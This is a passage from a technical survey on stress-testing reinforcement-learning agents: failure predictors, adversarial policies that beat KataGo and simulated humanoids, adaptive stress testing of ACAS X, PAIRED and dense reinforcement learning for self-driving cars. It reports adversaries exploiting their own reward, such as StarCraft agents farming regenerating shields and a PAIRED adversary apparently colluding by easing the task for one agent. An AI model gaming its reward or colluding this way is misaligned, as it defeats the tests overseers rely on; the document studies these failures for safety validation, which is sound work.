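Replay is a simpler alternative that reruns the scenarios in which the agent failed during training, starting with the most recent failures of the least noisy copy. On four of the five humanoids, this beat random testing with almost no programming effort. On the fifth, the agent now passed in every scenario where a failure had been recorded, so the search fell back on random testing. An agent can learn to handle the exact scenarios in which it once failed and still fail in similar ones. A predictor can find these similar scenarios, but replay misses them because it only reruns recorded failures.

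The driving result is stronger evidence that the predictor generalises. Uesato and colleagues trained those agents on tracks with sharper turns than normal, which cut the failure rate about twentyfold. As a result, fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur under the normal distribution, and none of those produced a crash when rerun. The predictor still found a crash within a handful of episodes, despite learning almost entirely from tracks outside the test distribution.

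The predictor reduced the number of episodes less for estimating p than for finding failures. The predictor-based estimator needed 750 driving episodes to come within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing, a 14-fold reduction. On the humanoid, it needed 15,000 compared with 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. An estimator has to sample every kind of failure that contributes much to p, while a search can concentrate on the few most dangerous poses.

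Uesato and colleagues argue that these results show good coverage, because a badly undersampled kind of failure would make the variance very large. As the pendulum example showed, a variance computed from the draws may not reveal such undersampling. But they also checked the estimates independently, by measuring p with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, then counting how often the estimates fell outside the target range.

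They also used the estimator to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid, spaced evenly through training. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish between them. The version chosen with the predictor-based estimator was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Checking this took 160,000 random episodes per version, or 231 days of processor time. The check also showed that reliability does not rise steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice. Falls are so rare late in training that the agent has little opportunity to learn from them.

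### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same scenarios?

This approach assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to those of the agent under test. A driving agent that has learned to go fast might lose control on a crest that its slower predecessors always crossed safely. The crest would then be recorded as harmless, and the search would keep choosing hairpins that the agent now handles well, so it could do worse than random testing. Uesato and colleagues concede that their approach is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones, and that a predictor that underestimates some risks will often make the estimate of p too low.

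Biagiola and Tonella built a testing tool called Indago on the same idea and raised another problem in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023). An agent acts partly at random during training, so a recorded failure may come from one unlucky action and reveal nothing about the scenario.

The most direct check is to rerun the training scenarios with the finished agent. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for three tasks that Indago had introduced as tests: parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright for 300 steps, and driving around a track from camera images (DonkeyCar). The percentages below follow from the counts and rounded failure rates in *DreamTest*.

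| Task | Training failures that failed again | Training passes that now failed | Final failures that had been passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| DonkeyCar | 62% | 6% | 44% |

The final agent was much more likely to fail in scenarios it had failed during training than in those it had passed, about 90 times as likely in Parking and about ten times in the other two tasks. But between 30% and 57% of its failures came from scenarios it had once passed, and replaying only the training failures would miss all of these. Some outcomes may have changed by chance rather than through learning, because each scenario was rerun only once.

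For a failure predictor, ranking failures above passes matters more than whether individual outcomes stay the same. Xu and colleagues trained a simple network, like the one Uesato and colleagues used for driving, on the outcomes of earlier versions of the agent. They then measured how often it rated a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass, where guessing would score 50%. In Parking, the network scored 65% on the old outcomes and 68% on the finished agent's. It scored 71% on both for the humanoid, and 70% and 69% for DonkeyCar. Although individual outcomes had changed, the network ranked the finished agent's outcomes about as well as those of the earlier versions.

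The ranking was mediocre, however, and it broke down outside the training data. When the car had to park in slots that had never been its target in training, the simple network scored 43%, worse than guessing. These agents also failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of the rerun scenarios, far more often than 1 in 110,000. The failures that remain at that lower rate could be less like the earlier ones, and results on these tasks don't show whether they are.

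Whether agents share failures may depend on why they fail. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared agents trained with different algorithms in the same environment. Many failures formed compact blocks in the space of scenarios. These blocks appeared across the training algorithms, in regions that a person could predict from the task itself. Other failures were isolated points that did not follow the predictions. Blocks that reflect a difficult part of the task are good targets for a predictor learned from weaker agents, unlike isolated failures, which may reflect a quirk of one network.

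Robot policies with no common training history can also share warning signs of failure. *ReAP* (2026) trained a monitor on runs of one policy to predict failure while the robot is acting, then tested it on another policy. A monitor trained on the policy OpenVLA scored 0.746 on the policy π₀, compared with 0.780 for one trained on π₀ itself. A monitor trained on π₀ scored 0.629 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.701 for one trained on OpenVLA. The monitor's task is easier than a failure predictor's because it uses the robot's progress during the run, whereas a failure predictor has to predict the outcome of a scenario in advance.

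A tester who doubts the assumption can run random testing in parallel with the predictor's search, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. This at most doubles the number of episodes. On the humanoid, the combined search would take at most 220,000 episodes on average if the predictor were useless, and about 66 if it worked as well as it did in the experiments.

For estimation, the combined method uses the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures, and the predictor's estimate otherwise. This limits how much testing is needed, but not the error. If the predictor misses a failure mode that is too rare for random testing to find, the method will use the predictor's estimate, which will usually be too low.

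### Better searches and better predictors

Indago replaces the random draws with a guided search. It starts from a scenario that caused a failure in training, finds the setting that most affects the predicted risk, and changes that setting to raise the risk. For instance, the parking agent may have learned to handle a crowded car park where it once failed, but turning the car to face away from its space could make it fail there again. Biagiola and Tonella reported that Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and that the failures were more varied. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends the method to also search for scenarios that differ from one another.

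Some of Indago's advantage may come from finding known failures again. Xu and colleagues point out that a search that starts from recorded failures can reproduce them, and that earlier comparisons counted these repeats as successes. They counted only new failures and gave each method 50 simulator runs. With the simple network as predictor, ranking random draws found 2.0 new failures in Parking, compared with 4.8 for Indago's guided search and 0.5 for random testing. On the humanoid, ranking found 11.6 and the guided search 10.8. When only new failures are counted, guided search has a clear advantage only in Parking.

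Improving the predictor helped more consistently. The predictors used by Uesato and colleagues and in Indago learn only from whether each episode passed or failed. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, also learns from each step in the training record. It trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see and do and whether the episode will end. To rate a scenario, DreamTest uses the world model to generate several imaginary episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. The tester doesn't need to run the simulator until after choosing which scenarios to try.

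DreamTest found 6.6 new failures in Parking, 21.5 on the humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar when it averaged ten predictors and used ranking as the search. The simple network found 2.7, 14.3 and 6.4 under the same conditions. DreamTest also did better than the simple network on unfamiliar parking slots, though its score fell from 82% on familiar scenarios to 63% on these.

All these methods require the training record, which an outside tester may not have. A developer who wants others to test an agent this way has to save and share the record.

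### A ladder of weaker opponents in Go

An adversary can also practice against weaker agents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this approach against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo is the agent under test, a failure is a game it loses, and the scenario is the sequence of moves the adversary plays.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The number of visits measures how much it searches for each move. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

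Wang and colleagues trained the adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

The adversary's network started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. To give it some wins to learn from, Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers publish the program's whole training history, so the adversary could begin against a small, early network that did no search. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. After eleven networks it had reached the strongest one, and seventeen further stages increased that network's search from 2 visits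 to 131,072. In these last stages, it had to win 75% of its games before moving on. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because KataGo's training method includes side tasks such as predicting who will control each point on the board.

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of the games that followed.

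A second adversary was trained against the protected program, using the full 28 stages. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Second adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
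| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the protected program and the others for the original. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing better Go.

The adversary did not learn this weakness from the early networks. The attack that worked against the first network in the curriculum did not transfer well to later ones, and the final attack did not transfer well to the first. A failure predictor trained on the early network's losses might therefore have mispredicted where the later networks fail. The curriculum relies on a weaker assumption than the predictor does, because each opponent must resemble the next closely enough for the adversary to keep winning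 some games, but the first need not resemble the last. But the adversary has to play a very large number of new games, whereas the predictor learns from episodes already run during training.

The ring attack transferred to some other strong programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Independently trained agents can therefore share a rare failure, and a strategy that a person can understand may transfer better than the exact moves of an adversary trained on one program.

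### Repeated attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

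In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, and new adversaries beat all three. They attacked KataGo again after its own training on ring positions had run for much longer. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the older design caused the blind spot.

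| Defence | KataGo's search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 visits | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Training the adversary took only 6% of the computing power used to train that KataGo network. The other three attacks were variations of the ring attack. They look almost the same to a person, and Tseng and colleagues judge them about equally easy to defend against, but a network trained to stop one did not reliably stop the next.

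Over the nine rounds, each adversary could beat nearly all the earlier versions of KataGo, while each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it searched at least a little. Old attacks no longer worked without further training, but they remained a good starting point for training the next one.

Tseng and colleagues then tested whether an adversary needs to train against the versions in between. They took an early adversary that could beat the original KataGo only when KataGo did not search, and trained it directly against the ninth-round version. With less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, the adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, its win rate levelled off at 4%. The adversary still found a failure after skipping eight versions, but its attack was much weaker against deeper search than the attack from the ninth round.

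In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the version of KataGo it was training to beat, which made those versions look more robust than the rest. The ninth-round adversary, which had trained for longer, beat all three even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that those versions were no safer than the others.

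## Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

The adversary that beat KataGo chose each move in response to the position on the board. Similarly, a tester can train an adversary against a car or an aircraft by letting the adversary pick a disturbance at each time step instead of fixing the whole sequence in advance.

Reinforcement learning needs a decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for what happens next, and a reward. Here the state s is the state of the simulator, the action a is the disturbance, and the next state is

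s′ = T(s, a, π(s)),

where T is one step of the simulator and π is the policy of the agent under test. Since π stays fixed, it is just another part of the world in which the adversary learns, like the friction of the road. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then applies.

An adversary that chooses disturbances one step at a time can reuse the promising start of a sequence. If five disturbances have put two aircraft on converging paths, it can keep those five and vary the rest. An optimiser that receives only one score per sequence has no information about which part to keep.

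### The reward in adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. In the version by Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, the adversary receives zero when the agent fails and a large penalty, written A here, if the episode ends without a failure. Each disturbance along the way should also earn log P(a | s), the logarithm of its probability in normal use. The total score of an episode is then

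G = Σ log P(a_t | s_t) if the agent failed,

G = Σ log P(a_t | s_t) − A if it passed.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a failing episode's score is the log-probability of its disturbance sequence. The most likely failure therefore scores highest among failures. A passing episode scores at most −A, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If P* is the probability of the most likely failure and A is larger than −log P*, that failure scores higher than every passing episode. The tester doesn't know P* in advance, so they make A very large. Koren and colleagues used 10,000 for a pole-balancing task and 100,000 for a car approaching a crosswalk.

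Suppose another car either holds its lane (probability 0.9) or swerves (0.1) at each of 20 steps, and the agent crashes after six swerves in a row. Random testing would produce a crash about once in 73,500 episodes. With A = 1,000, four possible episodes score as follows.

| Disturbances | Outcome | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six swerves at once | Crash | −13.8 | −13.8 |
| Five holds, then six swerves | Crash | −14.3 | −14.3 |
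| Twenty holds | Pass | −2.1 | −1,002.1 |
| Five swerves, then fifteen holds | Pass | −13.1 | −1,013.1 |

The most likely crash correctly ranks first. But the episode in which one more swerve would have caused a crash ranks last, below the one in which nothing happened.

### How the likelihood term steers away from failure

That ranking of the two passes causes trouble early in training, as the preference for ordinary scenarios did in the one-dimensional example. Suppose the adversary swerves with probability θ at every step, starting at the normal value of 0.1. Raising θ by 0.01 lowers the expected log-probability by about 0.44, while the extra crashes add only 0.008 when A is 1,000. Following even the exact gradient would therefore lower θ and make crashes rarer.

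Making A larger than about 55,000 reverses the direction of the exact gradient, but the adversary learns from sampled episodes. Only about one in 147 batches of 500 episodes contains a crash. In the other batches, every episode receives the same penalty, so only the log-probabilities distinguish one episode from another, and they favour fewer swerves. By the time θ has fallen to 0.05, crashes are about 60 times rarer than at the start.

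As an optional remedy, Koren and colleagues make the penalty depend on how close the episode came to failure. For the crosswalk, they used the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the episode. In the swerving example, the penalty could be proportional to how many swerves short of six the longest run was. A swerve lowers the log-probability by 2.2 more than a hold does, so any penalty above 2.2 per missing swerve makes extending the run worthwhile. The extra penalty disappears once the agent fails, so it does not change which failure scores highest.

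### Errors of sign

The signs are worth checking before implementing the method, because the published formulas disagree. Koren and colleagues print the reward for an ordinary step as −g(a) and recommend a g proportional to log P(a). Taken literally, this gives the adversary a reward of −log P(a), which is 2.3 for a swerve and 0.1 for a hold. Their explanation makes clear that they meant to favour likely disturbances. The sign of the final penalty also varies between their examples. A reward of log P(a | s) at each step and −A at the end of a passing episode avoids both problems.

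Their crosswalk example has the right sign but a different flaw. It penalizes each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the mean. One disturbance of four standard deviations therefore gets the same total penalty as four disturbances of one standard deviation each, even though under a normal distribution the single large one is about 400 times less likely than the four small ones together.

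Continuous disturbances cause another problem, because a probability density can exceed 1. If a steering error has a standard deviation of 0.1, its density at the mean is about 4, and the logarithm is +1.4. An adversary that chooses the mean error at every step accumulates a reward of 69 over 50 steps, and causing an early crash would reduce that total. Subtracting the logarithm of the highest possible density gives the most likely disturbance a reward of zero and every other disturbance a negative reward.

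### Near collisions between aircraft

The best-known use of the method is on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. A failure was a near mid-air collision, a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule given earlier. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, but the simulated pilots obeyed the first ACAS X instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

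The software came as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden, so the adversary could not observe s. Lee and colleagues had the adversary choose random seeds instead. A seed is a number that initializes the simulator's random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the adversary can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

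It chose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of sequences already tried. At each node it picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average score after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and c sets how strongly it favours seldom-tried ones. A further rule limits how fast new seeds enter, so that the search returns often enough to promising ones. After 2,000 visits, a node may hold about 320 seeds. Beyond the edge of the tree, the search finishes the encounter with random seeds. A passing encounter cost the adversary its miss distance, so it had a graded signal throughout.

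Lee and colleagues searched for near collisions from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, running 2,000 simulations from each, and found them from 18. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations from each start, they found near collisions from 25 of 100. Random testing found none on the two-aircraft problem when given the same computing time as the search, at any of the time limits they tried. When the search found no near collision from a starting situation, they could not tell whether it had missed one or none was possible.

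Random testing seems more promising when each test can draw a new starting situation. A separate evaluation of a later version, on about six million simulated encounters, put the near-collision rate at about 1 in 5,700. The search has the narrower aim of finding a likely near collision from a given starting situation.

Several two-aircraft failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one. Others required very aggressive flying. The most useful discovery involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

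### Opponents that share the environment

An adversary can also act as another player. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that controlled simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. Other researchers had trained these agents against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary received a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

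In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It never stood up, but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over or lost its way. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues made the runner always see its opponent in a typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse than before against the normal blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way.

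The adversaries did less well in other games. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, falling over means losing, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It won about 87% of games against one victim but only about 63% and 44% against two others, a smaller share than normal opponents won against those two. Against four-legged robots, no adversary won more than 12%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when they observe more of the opponent's body. The humanoid's body has 24 position values and the four-legged robot's has 15, but the two bodies also differ in other ways, including how easily they fall.

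### Why the win/loss reward was enough

These adversaries learned even though a reward at the end of the game resembles the pass/fail signal that stalls a failure search, probably because wins were not very rare. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all, which gives a rough idea of how an untrained adversary would do. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, these opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so the adversary had plenty of wins to learn from.

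They won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so the explanation is weaker there. If a game lasts 500 steps, 20 million steps make 40,000 games. An opponent that wins one game in 200 would win 200 times over those games even if it learned nothing, and about one training batch in seven would contain a win. At the humanoid's fall rate of 1 in 110,000, the same number of games would probably contain no wins.

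These victims also lost often to ordinary opponents. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversary found a new and more reliable way to beat them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a win/loss reward can uncover a failure that almost never happens. The 3% figure is also for a single training run, while the reported adversaries were the best of five, trained with settings chosen partly through a random search over 100 combinations.

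### A lead car that causes crashes

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, gave their adversary a reward at every step. It drove the lead car on a straight highway, and the agent under test followed, aiming to stay two seconds behind. The reward was

R = min(1/h, 100),

where h is the time headway, the gap between the cars divided by the follower's speed. At the intended two seconds the adversary earns 0.5 per step, and at half a second it earns 2.

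They tested two neural-network drivers, one trained to imitate recorded driving and one trained by reinforcement learning. The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², within one of four speed ranges. Each combination of driver and speed range had five training runs of 2,500 episodes, with episodes lasting up to five minutes.

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Collisions per run: imitation driver | Collisions per run: reinforcement-learning driver |
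|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

The imitation driver had 11,227 collisions in total. The other driver had 16, all when the lead car could exceed the speeds used in training. In earlier ten-hour tests with hand-designed manoeuvres, neither driver had crashed, and the imitation driver had looked safer because its smallest headway was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the other. The adversary revealed that when the gap exceeded two seconds, the imitation driver kept accelerating to close it, even if the car ahead was braking hard.

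Kuutti and colleagues present this as an advantage over manual testing, but the adversarial runs were far longer, at more than 8,000 hours in total. In the speed range where the adversary found crashes soonest, the first collision took an average of 245 episodes, or about 20 hours of driving, which is twice the length of the manual test. A fairer comparison would give a randomly driven lead car the same number of hours as the adversary.

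Each training run also converged on one way of causing crashes, which varied between runs. Training several adversaries from scratch therefore reveals more of these ways than training one for longer.

### Failures that no agent could avoid

Engineers learn little from a crash that no driver could have prevented. To filter out such cases, a second system can be run in the same scenario, with the adversary rewarded only when the tested system fails and the second one does not. Lee and colleagues did this with ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. They rewarded the adversary when ACAS X had a near collision and penalized it when TCAS had one. The adversary found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had a near collision, from 10 of 2,700 starting situations. With the roles reversed, it found 39 for TCAS, from 22 starting situations, which agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer.

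A tester who has no second system can train one. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED, in which a second agent, the antagonist, learns to do well in the scenarios that the adversary creates. The adversary's reward is the regret,

regret(x) = U_x(antagonist) − U_x(agent),

where U_x is the total reward that an agent earns in scenario x. Suppose the task is to reach the exit of a maze and faster solutions earn more.

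| Maze | Agent under test | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long winding route | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One short detour | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An adversary rewarded only for the agent's failure would get the same reward from each of the last three mazes, and walling off the exit would be the most reliable way to earn it. Regret is zero for the maze with the walled-off exit and highest for the one with the short detour. Failing to take the short detour is also the most informative failure, because that maze was the easiest of the three to solve.

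Dennis and colleagues designed PAIRED for training, so their agent learned alongside the adversary and the antagonist. In a hard test maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that minimised their reward. On a simulated hopping robot, the reward-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero once it could push at full strength, while PAIRED's regret-based adversary kept the task solvable. In a failure search, the agent under test would stay fixed, and only the adversary and the antagonist would learn.

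Regret is still a sparse signal when the agent almost never fails, because both agents pass in nearly every scenario and the regret is then zero. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that in one maze task the adversary must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. They found that it often settled too early on a narrow set of designs. On a car-racing task, the trained agent fell behind the antagonist at the start and never recovered, failing on simple round tracks even after 5 million steps. A fixed agent avoids this problem because it isn't being trained, but the antagonist can still get stuck. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that the adversary then has nothing further to teach. In a failure search, any failure that the antagonist has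 not learned to avoid would look unavoidable.

The adversary and the antagonist can also collude. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED on a robot whose joint resistance the adversary could change during the episode. The adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart, and made the task harder for one and easier for the other. The researchers never established how it told them apart, though the two agents may have visited different states. Fixing the disturbances before either agent runs would prevent this, but the adversary could then no longer respond to events. Lee and colleagues gave both aircraft systems the same seeds. This is only a partial safeguard, because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two encounters diverge.

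The usual estimate of regret is also biased. Dennis and colleagues take the antagonist's best result over several runs and subtract the agent's average. If two identical agents each succeed half the time, the estimate from five runs averages about 0.47, although the true regret is zero. An adversary could therefore raise the estimate by choosing scenarios whose outcomes depend on luck.

Even an exact regret can mislead in two ways. First, an antagonist trained on one scenario may learn to brake before a pedestrian appears, which makes the crash look avoidable even though no driver could have known to brake. Second, a flaw that both systems share produces no regret. The three-aircraft coordination problem affected both TCAS and ACAS X, so a search that compared the two would probably have missed the most useful failure Lee and colleagues found.

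### Adversaries that exploit their own reward

An adversary rewarded for near-failures can earn more by prolonging one than by causing a failure. In the highway test a collision ends the episode, and Kuutti and colleagues discounted later rewards by 1% per step. A crash earns at most 100 on its final step. If the adversary could hold the follower at a headway of 0.2 seconds indefinitely, it would earn 5 per step, for a discounted total of 500. The imitation driver crashed often enough that the adversary still found failures, but a driver that was better at following closely might never have crashed.

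Dharna and colleagues report a case from the game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for the damage it did to enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. Instead of destroying these units, the team let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

In *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), the adversary plays Minecraft and attacks a world model that predicts the video from the player's actions. The adversary is rewarded more when the predictions are worse. The world model keeps training on the errors that the adversary finds, whereas the agent under test in a failure search stays fixed. To keep the play realistic, Güzel and colleagues penalized the adversary for departing from a fixed policy that had learned from human players. At the lowest of three penalty weights, 0.5, the adversary began swinging the camera at roughly twice the speed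 seen in the stable runs. Weights of 1.0 and 1.5 suppressed this. The camera swings produced real prediction errors, but training on them used up the model's capacity without improving the predictions that mattered.

The penalty was c times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL = E[log π_adv(a | s) − log P(a | s)].

Here π_adv is the adversary's policy, P is the reference policy, and the average runs over the adversary's own choices. The second part is the log-likelihood term of adaptive stress testing. The first part rewards the adversary for staying random, and this changes what it ends up learning. If a failure earns R and the simulator has no other randomness, the best distribution over whole disturbance sequences is

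q(x) ∝ p_X(x) · exp(R · c(x) / c),

where c(x) is the failure indicator and c on its own is the penalty weight. Every failing sequence becomes more likely by the same factor, so likelier failures stay likelier. In the swerving example, R/c = 11 makes nearly half the episodes crash, and R/c = 20 makes almost all of them crash. The distribution then comes close to the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

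Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the single most likely failure sequence. In the swerving example, the most likely crash accounts for only 7% of the total failure probability. This narrow aim may help explain why the lunar-lander failures the method found were nearly all alike. With either objective, the search must still find a first failure.

### Keeping the disturbances plausible

A likelihood term penalizes implausible disturbances, but its accuracy depends on the model behind P. Lee and colleagues assumed that disturbances at different times are independent given the state of the simulator. In the swerving example, independence gives six swerves in a row a probability of one in a million. If a driver who has just swerved has a 50% chance of swerving again, the probability is about 1 in 320. The model can also overestimate how likely a failure is. Some of the aircraft failures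 involved a sudden climb or dive towards passing traffic, and Lee and colleagues judged these even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive a traffic alert first.

Hard limits are simpler because they need no probability model. Kuutti and colleagues capped the lead car's speed, braking and acceleration. But any behaviour within the limits counts as equally acceptable, so an adversary can brake at the maximum rate repeatedly for five minutes.

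Neither method distinguishes crashes by who caused them. Kuutti and colleagues object that the pedestrian would have been to blame in most of the collisions that adaptive stress testing found at a crosswalk. They also criticise an earlier adversary that rammed the tested car from behind at high speed. They instead put the adversary in front of the tested car, because the following driver is normally at fault in a collision.

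A more general approach would build the traffic rules into the search. The tester could remove any disturbance that breaks a rule, such as running a red light, or let the adversary break rules but count only crashes in which the tested car also broke one. The first version shrinks the search space, while the second needs a program that can determine fault. Both would discard some failures that matter, because real drivers do run red lights and a good driver avoids many of the resulting crashes. To find those failures, the tester can keep rule-breaking in the search and penalize it according to how often real drivers do it.

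## Training the adversary only on critical moments

An adversary that controls the traffic around a tested car may choose manoeuvres ten times a second, but few of those choices affect whether a crash follows. Dense reinforcement learning trains the adversary only on the moments when its choice can affect the outcome. Feng, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They mainly wanted to estimate how often a self-driving car would crash in ordinary traffic.

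The disturbances are the manoeuvres of the background vehicles, the simulated cars around the tested one. At each 0.1-second step, a background vehicle can change lanes left or right or choose one of 31 acceleration levels. The normal probability of each option comes from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. If the adversary controls eight vehicles, it has 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, combinations to choose from at each step.

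### Scoring the danger of each manoeuvre

The method finds critical moments with a measure from the group's earlier work. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, defined the criticality of a manoeuvre u in traffic situation s as

criticality = P(u | s) · P(crash | s, u).

The first factor is how often human drivers make the manoeuvre in that situation. The second is the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. The tester cannot calculate this chance directly because the car's software is a black box, so a surrogate model takes the car's place. The surrogate combined two standard formulas for how drivers follow other cars and change lanes.

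Suppose a background vehicle has three options:

| Manoeuvre | Normal probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Brake | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.42 |

The vehicle's own criticality is the sum, 0.00006. At each step, the method picks the vehicle with the highest criticality, provided it exceeds a threshold. If none does, the moment is uncritical and all the traffic behaves normally. In the 2021 test, the chosen vehicle followed its normal probabilities half the time and otherwise picked manoeuvres in proportion to their criticality. The last column shows the resulting probabilities.

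This fixed rule changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car, yet it needed about 500 times fewer tests than random testing for one simulated car and 6,000 times fewer for another, which had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. Dense reinforcement learning keeps the criticality measure but trains a neural network to decide how often to attack.

### Removing steps and reconnecting the rest

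A state is uncritical if the adversary's choice there makes no difference to the expected result:

q(s, a) = v(s) for every action a,

where q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a, and v(s) is the average over all actions. Because the score averages zero, such a step adds only noise to the policy gradient, and dropping it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The paper proves this in a version of the curse-of-rarity theorem for individual steps.

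Take an episode of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving, that ends in a crash worth a reward of 20. Only steps 300, 700 and 980 are critical. If g_t is the score at step t, the gradient estimate from this episode is

before editing: 20 · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀),

after editing: 20 · (g₃₀₀ + g₇₀₀ + g₉₈₀).

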